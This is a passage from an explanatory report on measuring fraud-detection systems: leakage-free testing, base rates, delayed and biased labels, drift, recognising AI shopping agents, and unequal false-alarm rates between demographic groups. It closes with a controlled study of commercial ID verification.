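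The agency has a better case for checking changes to bank details, where a thief can redirect someone's existing benefit. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* reports that the agency's tools flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers in about four weeks for phone requests that failed a security measure. The agency estimated that it had saved $19.9 million and said that the tools deter fraudsters.

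The agency argued that the requests came from thieves because up to 72 percent of the people flagged did not try again, which the spokesperson called "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate". Thieves give up when a check stops them, but many legitimate users at Google did too. At least 28 percent, or about 5,600 people, tried again, and the agency did not report how many of them were genuine. It could have learned more about those who did not by contacting a sample of beneficiaries at the addresses it had on file.

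## How detectors are tested and why results do not last

A detector's true and false positive rates are measured on past events, and detectors often perform better in these tests than in later use. Part of the difference comes from faults in the test or its labels. The rest appears later, because customers and criminals change their behaviour.

### The order of a sound test

A detector in use can learn only from the past, so a sound test splits the records by date. Researchers train the model on the earliest months, choose its settings on the next ones (the validation data) and keep the latest for the test. If they shuffle the events instead, the model can learn from fraud that happened after the events it is tested on. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) compared the two approaches on company purchasing records. Shuffling raised the models' scores by 0.08 to 0.12, on a measure where a perfect detector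 scores 1.

Engineers often add artificial frauds, made by blending real ones, to the data used to train a detector. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, blends of the test frauds end up in the training set. *ERP-RiskBench* reports that making this mistake on purpose with card payments raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which cannot exceed 1, by more than 0.15. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, found or suspected the same mistake in many published card-fraud studies. They then made it themselves with a very simple neural network, which appeared to catch 99.9 percent of fraud. The data set they examined covers only two days in September 2013, so no study based on it alone can show whether a detector would still work a month later.

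When data is split by date, the same customer can still appear in both the training and test sets. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, measured the effect of this kind of overlap in data on mortgages, hospital patients and hard drives. Models trained on other records of the loans in the test set had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.886 for models trained on different loans. Every record of a loan had the same label, so a model could do well just by recognising the loan. Splitting by date reduced the advantage from 0.061 to 0.043, and leaving an unused period between the training and test data reduced it to 0.032. None of this is fraud data, but if a thief uses a stolen card twenty times, a model could likewise do well by recognising the card.

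Whether the same people can appear in both the training and test data depends on whom the detector will score. Hendel argues that a model for new people needs a test on people absent from its training data, while a model for known people may use whatever the organisation knew about them at the time. A bank scoring existing customers can therefore train on their earlier payments, but a bank scoring new applicants has to keep all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set.

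The next step is to set the threshold before looking at the test data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls setting it on the test data "data snooping", because the detector gets information that nobody has before deployment. A researcher who can see the test scores can always find a threshold that gives a false positive rate of exactly 1 percent, but a bank that sets its threshold in June can't know what the rate will be in July.

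Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, followed this order, chose thresholds on validation data and ran the final test once. Wu estimated uncertainty by redrawing whole test days at random 1,000 times and recalculating the results. Payments on the same day resemble each other, so redrawing them individually would make the results look too certain. One training method caught 2.0 percentage points more of the stolen money than another, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 3.4 points.

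Detection rates are most uncertain where there are few attacks to test on. The threshold that caught 68 of Telenor's 87 known takeovers had a true positive rate of 78 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 68 to 86 percent. This interval assumes the takeovers were unrelated, and it should be wider if one gang was behind many of them.

### One detector, four measures

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on the measure. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000,000 legitimate logins and 100 takeovers, and gives these results at four thresholds.

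| False positive rate | Legitimate logins flagged | Takeovers caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 100 | 0.05% |

A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is 5 percent, because at the third threshold the detector flags 5 percent of legitimate logins and misses 5 percent of takeovers.

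A precision-recall curve plots precision against the share of takeovers caught. Here precision never rises above 1 percent, and the average precision is about 0.5 percent. At 1 percent precision, a team that reviews 100 alerts would find one takeover and 99 false alarms.

The ROC curve looks so good because it does not depend on the base rate. With a million takeovers instead of 100, the curve would be the same, but precision at the first threshold would be 99 percent. Wu and the money laundering detection study *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) therefore prefer precision-recall curves for rare fraud. However, two services with different fraud rates cannot compare their precision-recall curves directly.

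The equal error rate gives equal weight to the share of takeovers missed and the share of legitimate logins flagged. In this example, that means challenging 50,000 customers to stop 95 thieves. Precision at an alert budget measures how many of the alerts a security team can review are real takeovers, but it gives little indication of how often customers face false alarms. The most useful results to publish are the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at a threshold fixed in advance, because anyone can then recalculate the precision for their own base rate.

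### Late reports, blocked events and unanswered checks

All of these measures assume that the labels are correct, but fraud is recorded as legitimate until someone discovers it. A cardholder may not notice a strange payment until her statement arrives, and a bank may need months to detect a synthetic identity. A model trained on last month's events therefore learns to treat the undiscovered fraud as normal, and a test on those events counts correct alerts about it as false positives.

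In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH*, only 14.5 percent of the 2,995 criminal payments have a label. If a test counted the rest as legitimate, a perfect detector that flagged exactly those 2,995 payments would have a measured precision of 14.5 percent. When labels are missing because reports arrive late, a bank can reduce the problem by waiting until most reports have arrived before it uses a month's data, but the model then learns nothing from the newest attacks.

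A bank eventually learns whether most of the payments and applications it allowed were legitimate, but it learns little about the ones it blocked, however long it waits. A blocked payment has no victim to report it, and a rejected application never becomes an account that could default.

Organisations sometimes fill this gap by counting a lack of response as fraud, as the IRS did with some unanswered letters. Suppose a service flags 1,000 logins, 100 by thieves and 900 by the accounts' owners. It sends everyone an extra check and counts each person who does not pass as a thief. The table shows how much this can distort the result. It uses the pass rates that Google measured for two kinds of check and applies its figures for phishers to all thieves.

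| Extra check | Thieves who fail | Owners who fail | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a text message | 96 | 342 | 44% | 10% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 92 | 855 | 95% | 10% |

Both rows use the same detector. It looks almost perfect with the second check because hardly any owners complete that check, so a service that measures precision this way can raise its score by making its checks harder to pass. If the service counted unanswered checks as unknown, it could say only that precision with text messages was at most about 44 percent.

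### Releasing a few flagged events at random

The direct way to learn whether flags are correct is to let a few flagged events through and see what happens. Suppose a bank flags 10,000 payments in a month and releases 200 of them (2 percent), chosen at random. If customers later report 30 of the 200 as fraudulent, the detector's estimated precision is 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 21 percent.

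The released payments can also improve the next model. Each one stands for 50 flagged payments, so the bank can give it a weight of 50 in training instead of guessing the labels of the other 49.

If each missed fraud costs the bank $500 and each legitimate payment stopped costs it $20, the release costs the bank $15,000 in fraud and saves it $3,400 in false alarms, a net cost of $11,600 a month. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many releases and cost about four times as much.

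Staff have to choose at random which blocked payments to release, because releasing only those that look harmless will make the estimate of precision too low. A bank can exclude very large payments to limit its losses, but then it learns nothing about them. It also has to refund the customers whose money it knowingly put at risk. Random release is much harder to justify where no refund can repair the damage, as with a login to someone's medical records. There, the service could instead keep the block and contact a random sample of owners in another way, though this takes staff time and loses some information about people it can't reach.

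### Simulated attackers, artificial data and vendors' tests

A detection rate for simulated attackers shows only how well the detector does against the researchers' idea of an attacker. It can be too high if the simulation leaves traces that no real thief would, such as attempts at suspiciously regular times. Rules could also be fitted to the attacks they are supposed to discover, so the test plan of Ghantasala and colleagues has them written by someone who sees only the training period.

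Artificial records of whole payments raise the same difficulty. Wu trained the same kind of model on an artificial set of card payments and on real online purchases. Average precision was 0.93 on the artificial data and 0.55 on the real data, even though the real data had a higher fraud rate, which should have made a high score easier to achieve. The model seems to have detected the artificial frauds largely by their amounts. Without features derived from the amount, average precision on the artificial data fell to 0.34. The comparison between the two data sets is imperfect because they also contain different features.

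Tests by vendors are difficult to judge because companies often keep the absolute figures secret, as Revolut did. A buyer can instead ask the vendor to score last spring's logins without telling it which ones were takeovers.

Even that test can go wrong if the vendor uses today's list of abusive IP addresses, because the list will include addresses that victims reported after the takeovers in the test. The vendor has to use the list as it stood at the moment of each login. This is easy to get wrong in a large system, and *KONTOGRAPH* describes automatic checks that found errors that reviewers had missed.

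### How customers, attacks and the base rate change

A sound test can still become out of date. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of legitimate logins made at home and half of those made abroad. In a February test with hardly any travel, its false positive rate is about 1 percent. In August, if 3 percent of legitimate logins come from abroad, the unchanged model has a false positive rate of about 2.5 percent.

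*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports a model whose average precision fell from 0.925 in the validation period to 0.537 in a later test period, while its AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.853. Fraud also became rarer, which by itself lowers average precision. But AUC does not depend on the fraud rate, so the model had become worse at distinguishing fraud from legitimate transactions.

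Criminals also respond to the detector. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, simulated this with the bank's account-opening data. They added two invented features that helped reveal fraud in the training period but not in the test period, as if fraudsters had adapted. The 50 models they trained relied so heavily on these features that they failed to learn some useful patterns in the others. The models that looked best before the change were not the best after it, so choosing the model with the best test results can mean choosing the one that depends most on a fraud pattern criminals will soon abandon.

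Precision also changes with the base rate. If takeovers became ten times as common and the hypothetical detector kept its first threshold, its precision would rise from 1 to 9 percent, but it would miss 900 takeovers instead of 90.

Account takeover may have become more common in autumn 2026. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A detector trained on older attacks may therefore still recognise many of these, but a review team sized for the summer's workload could be too small. The warning covers cyberattacks in general, so it does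 not show how much more common account takeover has become.

Organisations can watch for drift, but overall figures may hide it. Wu tracked how much each feature mattered to a card-fraud model from month to month. The features' importance shifted nearly five times as much for fraudulent payments as for all payments. This was a small exploratory test on the artificial data, but fraud is generally such a small share of payments that it can change completely with little effect on the average. Because fraud takes time to confirm, Wu suggests also watching the highest-scoring 1 percent of payments, which a bank can examine at once.

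### When a model trains on its own decisions

Retraining on recent data is the usual response to drift, but the model's past decisions affect the new labels. In the earlier account-opening example, the model caught 680 of 1,000 frauds and rejected 4,950 honest applicants. If the bank labels everyone it rejected as a fraudster and adds the 320 frauds it later discovers, its next training set will contain 5,950 applications labelled as fraud, 83 percent of them from honest people.

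When a bank rejects honest applicants and labels them as fraudulent, the next model learns to reject people who resemble them. The bank will not notice, because its validation data has the same faulty labels. When the new model rejects a similar honest applicant, the test counts the rejection as correct.

Pombal and colleagues ran this loop on the real applications. They retrained the model month by month, labelled as fraud everything that earlier versions had flagged, and compared the results with the true labels. The bank would have believed throughout that its false positive rate was 5 percent, while the true rate roughly tripled. Among older applicants, the true rate rose from 8 to 30 percent. Leaving out the oldest training data seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and true rates.

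The experiment assumes that the bank never finds out that a rejected applicant was honest. A bank should do better if it reviews some rejections and corrects the labels, or if it lets through a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, but the researchers tested neither approach.

### AI agents that log in and buy for customers

AI agents that browse and shop for people cause a new kind of drift, because a legitimate session may no longer involve a person typing or moving a mouse. An agent that runs on a company's servers also has an unfamiliar device and IP address. A detector trained on human customers can flag the agent as a bot or a thief.

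Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. A model trained on their typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students, and from each other, almost perfectly. Cloudflare's commercial bot detector caught only one of the seven agents. However, the new model's training data included all seven. The study describes an ordinary 80–20 split of the sessions and does not mention keeping each student's sessions on the same side of the split. The result therefore shows that these agents behaved differently from these students, but not that the model would recognise a new agent or later versions of these seven.

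Older detectors have only two categories, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested four such models on 1,025 sessions by an AI agent. Three classified between 30 and 39 percent of the sessions as human, and the fourth classified all of them as bots. Adding a third category for agents removed the errors in this test. The test may have been too easy, because the human sessions came from people solving puzzles designed to keep bots out, while the agent filled in forms and read web pages, so a model could partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

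A thief with a stolen password can use the same agent as the customer, so recognising the agent doesn't show whether the account's owner sent it. A service that blocks every agent will lock out some customers, but trusting them all gives thieves a way in.

The number of legitimate users affected is still small but growing. The British retailer John Lewis said that AI agents' share of searches had risen from 0.3 to 2.5 percent within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). If their share of legitimate logins rose the same way, the false positive rate of a detector that flagged 1 percent of people and every agent would rise from 1.3 to 3.5 percent. Logins and purchases by agents may grow more slowly than searches. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers cited by Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want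 AI bots at checkout*, only 7 percent would let an AI assistant buy things under preset conditions without their approval.

### Proposals for recognising a customer's agent

Payment networks want agents to identify themselves so that merchants need not guess from behaviour. Visa warns that bot detection "can mistakenly block legitimate agentic transactions" and proposes the Trusted Agent Protocol. An approved agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the merchant checks the signature with a matching public key, so a program without the secret key cannot impersonate that agent. Mastercard has a similar system, Agent Pay. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*, written for Cloudflare, that both systems use Web Bot Auth, an emerging method for signing web requests. Cloudflare worked on the systems with the two networks.

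Identity and standards bodies have a less visible part in this. According to ETCentric's *Visa Intros Agentic Shopping Protocol as AI Shopping Surges*, Visa says its protocol aligns with the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet; the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards; and EMVCo, which maintains card payment standards. This is Visa's own description, not an endorsement by the three bodies.

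Signatures are voluntary, as Wang and colleagues point out, and criminals can leave them out. Some honest agents don't sign their requests either, so a merchant cannot treat a missing signature as proof of fraud. But it also can't accept every unsigned bot. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that transactions started by malicious bots rose by 25 percent in six months, and by 40 percent in the US.

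A valid signature shows which agent is calling, but the merchant also needs to know what the customer allowed it to do. In September 2026 Mastercard introduced a virtual card that people can give to an agent, with limits on how much the agent can spend and where. Sataua describes a companion record, called Verifiable Intent, that shows who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy. Such a record could help settle disputes, but a thief who has taken over an account might be able to authorise their own agent.

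Six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, want rules that require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, The Express Tribune reports. Disclosure would let a bank compare an agent's sessions with earlier agent sessions instead of with the customer's typing and devices. It would not settle who pays for a mistake. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company pointed to the Verifiable Intent record but did not name anyone. Banks will also have to decide how to label such a purchase in their training data, since no thief made it and the customer did not ask for it.

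## Unequal false alarm rates between groups

An overall false positive rate is an average, so it can look acceptable while one group of honest people faces a far higher rate of false alarms than everyone else. Suppose 100,000 honest people apply to a bank, 90,000 of them under 50 and 10,000 aged 50 or over. The bank's model wrongly flags 4.5 percent of the younger applicants (4,050 people) and 9.5 percent of the older ones (950 people). The overall rate is 5 percent (5,000 people), which just meets the limit in the account-opening studies, but the bank rejects honest older applicants at more than twice the rate of honest younger ones.

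This model fails predictive equality, which requires that legitimate people in every group face the same false positive rate. Researchers often measure how close a model comes by dividing the lowest group rate by the highest, which here gives 4.5/9.5, or 47 percent. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) treats a ratio of at least 80 percent as fair, following a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

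To meet the predictive equality standard exactly and still flag 5 percent overall, the bank would have to flag 450 fewer honest older applicants and 450 more honest younger ones. A model can meet this standard without raising fewer false alarms, because the standard concerns only how they are spread across groups.

### What different standards compare

| Standard | What must be equal in every group |
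|---|---|
| Predictive equality | False positive rate, the share of legitimate people flagged |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate, the share of fraud caught |
| Equalized odds | Both of these rates |
| Equal flagging rates (demographic parity) | Share of all people flagged, honest or not |
| Equal precision | Share of flagged people who are fraudsters |

The name "equal opportunity" suits decisions such as hiring, where a positive result benefits the person. In fraud detection, a positive result is closer to an accusation, and equal opportunity means only that thieves are equally likely to be caught whichever group they claim to belong to. Predictive equality matters more to honest customers. Pombal and colleagues use it for account opening because a false alarm there denies someone a bank account.

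Requiring equal flagging rates across groups works badly for fraud detection when fraud rates differ. If 1 percent of applications in one group are fraudulent and 2 percent in another, a perfect detector flags 1 and 2 percent and fails the standard. To pass, it would have to flag some honest applicants or miss some fraudulent ones. In *Multiple Attribute Fairness*, M Y, Ravindran and colleagues (2022) at Adobe make this objection about online payments, where they found that fraud rates differed greatly between countries. They also consider exact equality of any error rate impractical because traffic and fraud change daily.

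### Why equal precision and equal detection force unequal false alarms

When fraud rates differ, equal precision and equal detection make equal false positive rates impossible for any realistic detector. Let b be a group's base rate, t its true positive rate and v its precision. The precision formula then gives the group's false positive rate as

f = [b/(1 − b)] · [(1 − v)/v] · t

If v and t are the same in both groups, f must be higher in the group with the higher b. The next table shows this for two groups of 10,000 applicants, where the system catches 50 percent of fraud in each group with a precision of 20 percent.

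| | Group with 1% fraud | Group with 2% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 50 | 100 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 200 | 400 |
| All honest applicants | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 4.1% |

An honest person in the group with more fraud is twice as likely to face a false alarm, although the model is equally accurate for both groups by two of the five standards. To lower that group's false alarm rate to 2.0 percent, the bank could flag only 198 of the group's honest applicants. If it still caught 100 frauds, precision would rise to 34 percent, and an alert would indicate a different probability of fraud in each group. If precision stayed at 20 percent, the bank would catch only about 50 of the group's 200 frauds.

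The bank therefore has to decide which inequality does the least harm.

### Where the gaps come from

Pombal and colleagues tested several causes of unequal false alarm rates by adding invented columns to a bank's records of more than 500,000 real applications. One column assigned each applicant to group A or B, so the researchers knew exactly how the groups differed. They created ten random versions of each condition and trained six types of model, each with 50 settings. They compared error rates for the models that caught the most fraud at an overall false positive rate of 5 percent.

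| Invented condition | Result for group A |
|---|---|
| The groups differ only in size, by up to 99 to 1 | No disadvantage on average, but sometimes a large gap in either direction |
| A has two or four times B's fraud rate | More false alarms, less missed fraud |
| Two added features reveal fraud in B but not in A | More false alarms, more missed fraud |
| Wrong labels make A look twice as fraudulent as B | More false alarms |
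| Wrong labels hide A's higher fraud rate | Roughly equal error rates |

The result for group size is only partly reassuring, because a bank usually uses one model, not the average of ten, and that model may treat a small group badly by chance.

The third condition resembles a real problem. The researchers explain that fraudsters tend to pose as older people, who get larger credit lines, but give fake email addresses. Checking the email address therefore separates fraudsters from honest people better in one age group than in another, even if both groups have the same fraud rate.

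The fourth condition simulates the retraining loop described earlier, in which a bank trains its next model on false alarms it never discovered.

### Why hiding the group from the model may not help

Deleting age, sex or nationality from the data does not always remedy unequal false alarm rates. Models without access to the group had balanced error rates when group A simply had more fraud, but hiding the group widened the gap in false positive rates when fraud was easier to detect in group B.

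Suppose, for example, that two equally large groups have the same fraud rate, and the model checks whether an email address looks disposable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters with such an address | 10% | 50% |
| Honest applicants with such an address | 10% | 1% |

In group A, the address does not help distinguish fraudsters from honest applicants, and a model trained with group membership as an input can learn to give it no weight there. A model without that input learns from the combined data, in which 30 percent of fraudsters and 5.5 percent of honest applicants have such an address, so it uses the address as a sign of fraud. If it flags everyone who has one, it wrongly flags 10 percent of honest applicants in group A and 1 percent in group B.

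Other features can also reveal a person's group. The survey *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) describes an experiment in which a model predicted people's gender from 350 typing features with 95.6 percent accuracy. Typing speed alone was not enough, because men and women typed at very similar speeds. A bank that deletes gender but keeps detailed typing records may therefore still have data that reveals gender.

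The Adobe researchers found that their payment model's false positive rates differed between countries, even though it used no protected attributes. They note that leaving out such attributes is the standard way to avoid disparate treatment, the US legal term for explicit discrimination. Leaving them out does not prevent disparate impact, where a practice affects groups unequally whatever its inputs. A company that never records an attribute also has trouble finding out whether false positive rates differ between the groups it defines.

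### What fairer models cost in missed fraud

A bank can choose a fairer model without changing how any model learns. In their 2021 study of the account-opening data, Cruz and colleagues searched through thousands of combinations of model types and settings, and gave each candidate a mark:

α · share of fraud caught + (1 − α) · fairness ratio

The fairness ratio is the lowest false positive rate among the age groups divided by the highest. The best-balanced version of the search adjusts α as it runs. If the candidate models so far catch plenty of fraud but are unfair, it lowers α to give fairness more weight.

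An ordinary search found models that caught 68.4 percent of fraud on new data. Their fairness ratio, the lower group's false alarm rate divided by the higher group's, was 35.2 percent. At that ratio, a bank that wrongly flags 4 percent of one age group wrongly flags 11.4 percent of another. The fairness-aware search raised the ratio to 74.2 percent but lowered the share of fraud caught to 64.0 percent. The search results are averages over 15 runs.

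The fairer models approved 411 more legitimate older applicants a month. With roughly 80,000 applications a month and a fraud rate of 1 percent, they would also have missed about 35 more frauds a month. Because both searches aimed for the same overall limit of 5 percent, the fairer models presumably rejected several hundred more younger applicants. Whether this trade-off is good depends on how much a rejection harms each group, which the study did not measure.

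*FairGBM* builds fairness into training instead. It modifies the boosted trees of LightGBM as follows:

1. After each tree, compare the groups' false positive rates.
2. If the gap exceeds the permitted size, increase a penalty in proportion to the excess.
3. Fit the next tree to errors that include this penalty, so that false alarms count for more in the worst-affected group and less in the others.

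In the third step, the false positive rate cannot guide training directly because it changes only when someone crosses the threshold, so it doesn't show which small changes to the model would help. The method instead trains on a smooth substitute, ln(1 + e^f) for each legitimate applicant with log-odds f, and uses the real rates to adjust the penalty.

Cruz and colleagues trained 100 versions with each method and chose among them by giving 75 percent of the weight to catching fraud and 25 percent to fairness. They aimed for the 5 percent limit with every method.

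| Method | Fairness ratio between age groups | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LightGBM | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| FairGBM | 87.5% | 65.9% |
| Reweighting with random search | 84.6% | 37.4% |
| Reweighting with grid search | 98.4% | 23.7% |

The ordinary models in this comparison had already given up some detection for fairness, which may explain why FairGBM seems to improve both. When LightGBM was tuned only to maximise detection, its fairness ratio was about 33 percent. With 95 percent of the weight on catching fraud, FairGBM was still fairer than the ordinary models, and its detection was not significantly different. FairGBM therefore probably improves fairness with less loss of detection, but it takes 2.4 times as long to train.

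The last row shows why a fairness ratio means little by itself. A model that flagged 5 percent of people at random would be almost perfectly fair but catch only 5 percent of fraud.

### Correcting faulty labels

Neither of these methods can repair labels that are wrong more often in one group. Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, tried to correct such labels before training. They used the artificial version of the account-opening data, shuffled the ages to remove any real link between age and fraud, and then reversed 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels in the older group.

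When fraud is rare, even the lowest of these error rates can make most fraud labels wrong. Among 10,000 older applicants with a fraud rate of 1.15 percent, reversing 5 percent of labels marks 494 honest people as fraudsters. It leaves 109 real fraudsters correctly labelled, so 82 percent of the fraud labels are wrong.

The method flags labels that a model predicts with low confidence, that differ from those of the ten most similar applicants, or whose reversal would bring the groups' fraud rates closer together. It reverses the most suspicious ones until each group's labelled fraud rate is within 5 percent of the overall rate. With 5 percent of the older group's labels reversed, a model trained on the corrected data had an AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.813 for an earlier correction method. With 20 percent reversed, the AUCs were 0.799 and 0.752.

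The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the older method's score is averaged over 50 randomly chosen settings. More importantly, the new method is designed to equalise flagging rates rather than achieve predictive equality. This is harmless here only because the researchers set equal true fraud rates for the groups. In real data where fraud rates differ, the method would relabel fraud as legitimate or honest people as fraudsters.

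The method can do this even when the true fraud rates are equal. In two age groups of 10,000 people each, the faulty labels would put the fraud rate at 6.0 percent among older applicants, 1.15 percent among younger ones and 3.6 percent overall. By the published formula, the method would remove about 226 fraud labels from the older group and add about 226 to the younger group, where nearly all of them would go to honest people.

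### Separate thresholds for separate groups

The most direct correction is to keep the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. In the opening example, the bank would raise the threshold for older applicants until it wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, and lower it for younger applicants.

The Adobe researchers did this by country. They tried a range of thresholds for each, discarded those with unusually high false positive rates, and chose the remaining threshold with the best balance of precision and recall. They repeated this until every country's rate was within two standard deviations of the average. The gaps narrowed considerably, and false positive rates fell to about 0.1 percent both for the country with the most payments and for all the others combined. The shares of fraud missed still differed, at 25 and 35 percent.

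But their definition of fairness is very loose. If half the countries had a false positive rate of 1 percent and half had 9 percent, the average would be 5 percent and the standard deviation 4 points, so every country would pass. They also suggest setting thresholds for combinations, such as country and sex, that have at least 100 payments. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, 100 payments usually contain no false positives, so they are far too few to set a threshold.

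Separate thresholds work with any score and require only each group's error rates, not a new model. They can equalise those rates exactly on the data used to set the thresholds. But the system needs information about each person's group when it makes the decision. Cruz and colleagues object that companies would have to ask all their customers for their ethnicity, religion or other sensitive details. The fairness-aware search and FairGBM need this information only while the bank builds and tests the model.

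Separate thresholds also mean treating two people with the same score differently, which may itself be disparate treatment. This objection is stronger if the score means the same thing in both groups. If an output of 10 percent corresponds to 10 percent fraud among younger applicants but only 5 percent among older ones, a higher threshold for older people corrects an error. If the probabilities are right for both, the bank would knowingly accept riskier applications from one group to spread false alarms more evenly. Fraudsters could also exploit the higher threshold by stealing identities from that group.

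Thresholds based on the length of a user's login history, like those tried on Telenor's data, avoid much of this difficulty because the service does not have to ask users about themselves.

### How particular groups come to look unusual

The evidence is stronger for some groups than for others. In the table, "measured" means researchers compared false alarms between groups, and "inferred" means the way the scores work suggests a gap.

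| Group | Why honest behaviour can look risky | Evidence of more false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent users | Browsers and networks change between logins | Measured at Telenor |
| Older people | Fraudsters often pose as older applicants | Measured at one bank, for new accounts; inferred for logins |
| Customers in certain countries | Fraud rates and payment habits differ | Measured by Adobe researchers, for payments |
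| Migrants and travellers | The country, network and time zone change together | Inferred |
| People who share devices | One phone appears on several accounts | Inferred |
| VPN users | Their location appears to jump | Inferred |
| Disabled people | Assistive software changes or replaces typing | Inferred |

Infrequent users may also have trouble with typing checks. Parkinson and colleagues note that services typically record a person's typing once and then rely on that record for weeks or months. Their participants were harder to recognise after seven weeks. A service could update the record whenever a daily user logs in, but it would always compare a monthly user's typing with an old record.

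The problem lasts longer for a migrant than for a traveller, because she doesn't return to her old network and location. She may also have given up the phone number the service sends codes to. The Adobe comparison doesn't establish how often this leads to false alarms, because it groups payments by country and not by whether the customer has moved.

Sharing a phone is much more common in some countries than in others. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google survey of smartphone users in eight countries. The share who shared a phone with someone in their household was 8 percent in Japan, 9 percent in Germany, 40 percent in Kenya and 73 percent in India. In the earlier payment example, a phone already used on other accounts made the payment look much riskier. A model that learned this pattern in Germany could wrongly flag an Indian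 family sharing a phone as a fraud ring.

Phone theft causes a related problem, because a victim has to log in from a new device, which looks suspicious, and no longer has the old one to approve the login. More than half of the users surveyed in Kenya and Nigeria had had a phone stolen, compared with 2 percent in Japan.

For disabled people, the concern is partly missing data, since someone who dictates text leaves no typing rhythm to compare. Assistive software may also trigger detectors, because malware uses the same functions to read the screen and operate other apps. In a 2022 analysis at Google, using these functions was the second most important technique in Android malware. A detector that treats an active screen reader as a warning sign could catch some malware but also flag blind customers.

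The Google survey can't show how many people this affects. In Kenya, 78 percent of users said they used accessibility features, compared with 7 percent in Germany, but one of the most common features was larger text, which many people without disabilities use. Kleidermacher and colleagues did not measure false alarms or lockouts for any of these groups.

The one large comparison of typing and mouse movements across groups concerns cheating in exams. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for Cheating Ring Detection* (2024) used data from about 127,000 people who took the Duolingo English Test. Its model is meant to detect when one person sits the test under several names. It told different people apart in about 98 to 99 percent of cases across ages, genders and regions.

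Figures of 98 and 99 percent correspond to false positive rates of 2 and 1 percent, so one group could face twice as many false alarms as another even though the figures are close. A false alarm in the exam also means mistaking two people for one, whereas at login it means failing to recognise the same person. The result therefore does not show that typing checks at login are equally reliable for everyone.

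### What a controlled demographic test looks like

Some evidence of unequal treatment is only an allegation or a warning. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* reports that the Labor Department's watchdog warned of potential discrimination in the online identity checks that US states adopted for unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's Login.gov service, tested five commercial ID verification products on volunteers.

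These products compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. They do not score behaviour, so the results do not measure how often a login or payment model flags each group, but the study's method is still useful here.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,991 people who completed the checks. GSA recruited them from five racial and ethnic groups across the country. Each person stated their age, gender, race and skin tone, then tried all five products in random order on their own phone. Nobody learned whether they had passed, so a rejection could not affect how they approached the next product. Staff reviewed the attempts by hand to exclude fraud, so nearly every rejection was an error.

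With 13 demographic categories and five products, some gaps would look significant by chance. To account for this, the researchers redrew each product's participants at random 1,000 times and recorded the largest change in any category's rejection rate each time. They used these changes to calculate a margin around the product's overall rate, and called the product inequitable if any category's rate fell outside it.

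| Product (code name) | Legitimate people rejected | Range treated as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones (more rejections) |
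| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Hedgehog's results show that a product can treat groups equally and still treat them badly. The ranges are also so wide that Badger could have rejected 7 percent of one group and 22 percent of another without failing the test, so passing means only that the study did not detect a difference. Fatima and colleagues left out people who abandoned the study, who may have been less comfortable with the technology, so the rejection rates may be too low. These results were preliminary, and GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* describes plans for a fuller analysis, including whether people with newer or more expensive phones are rejected less often.

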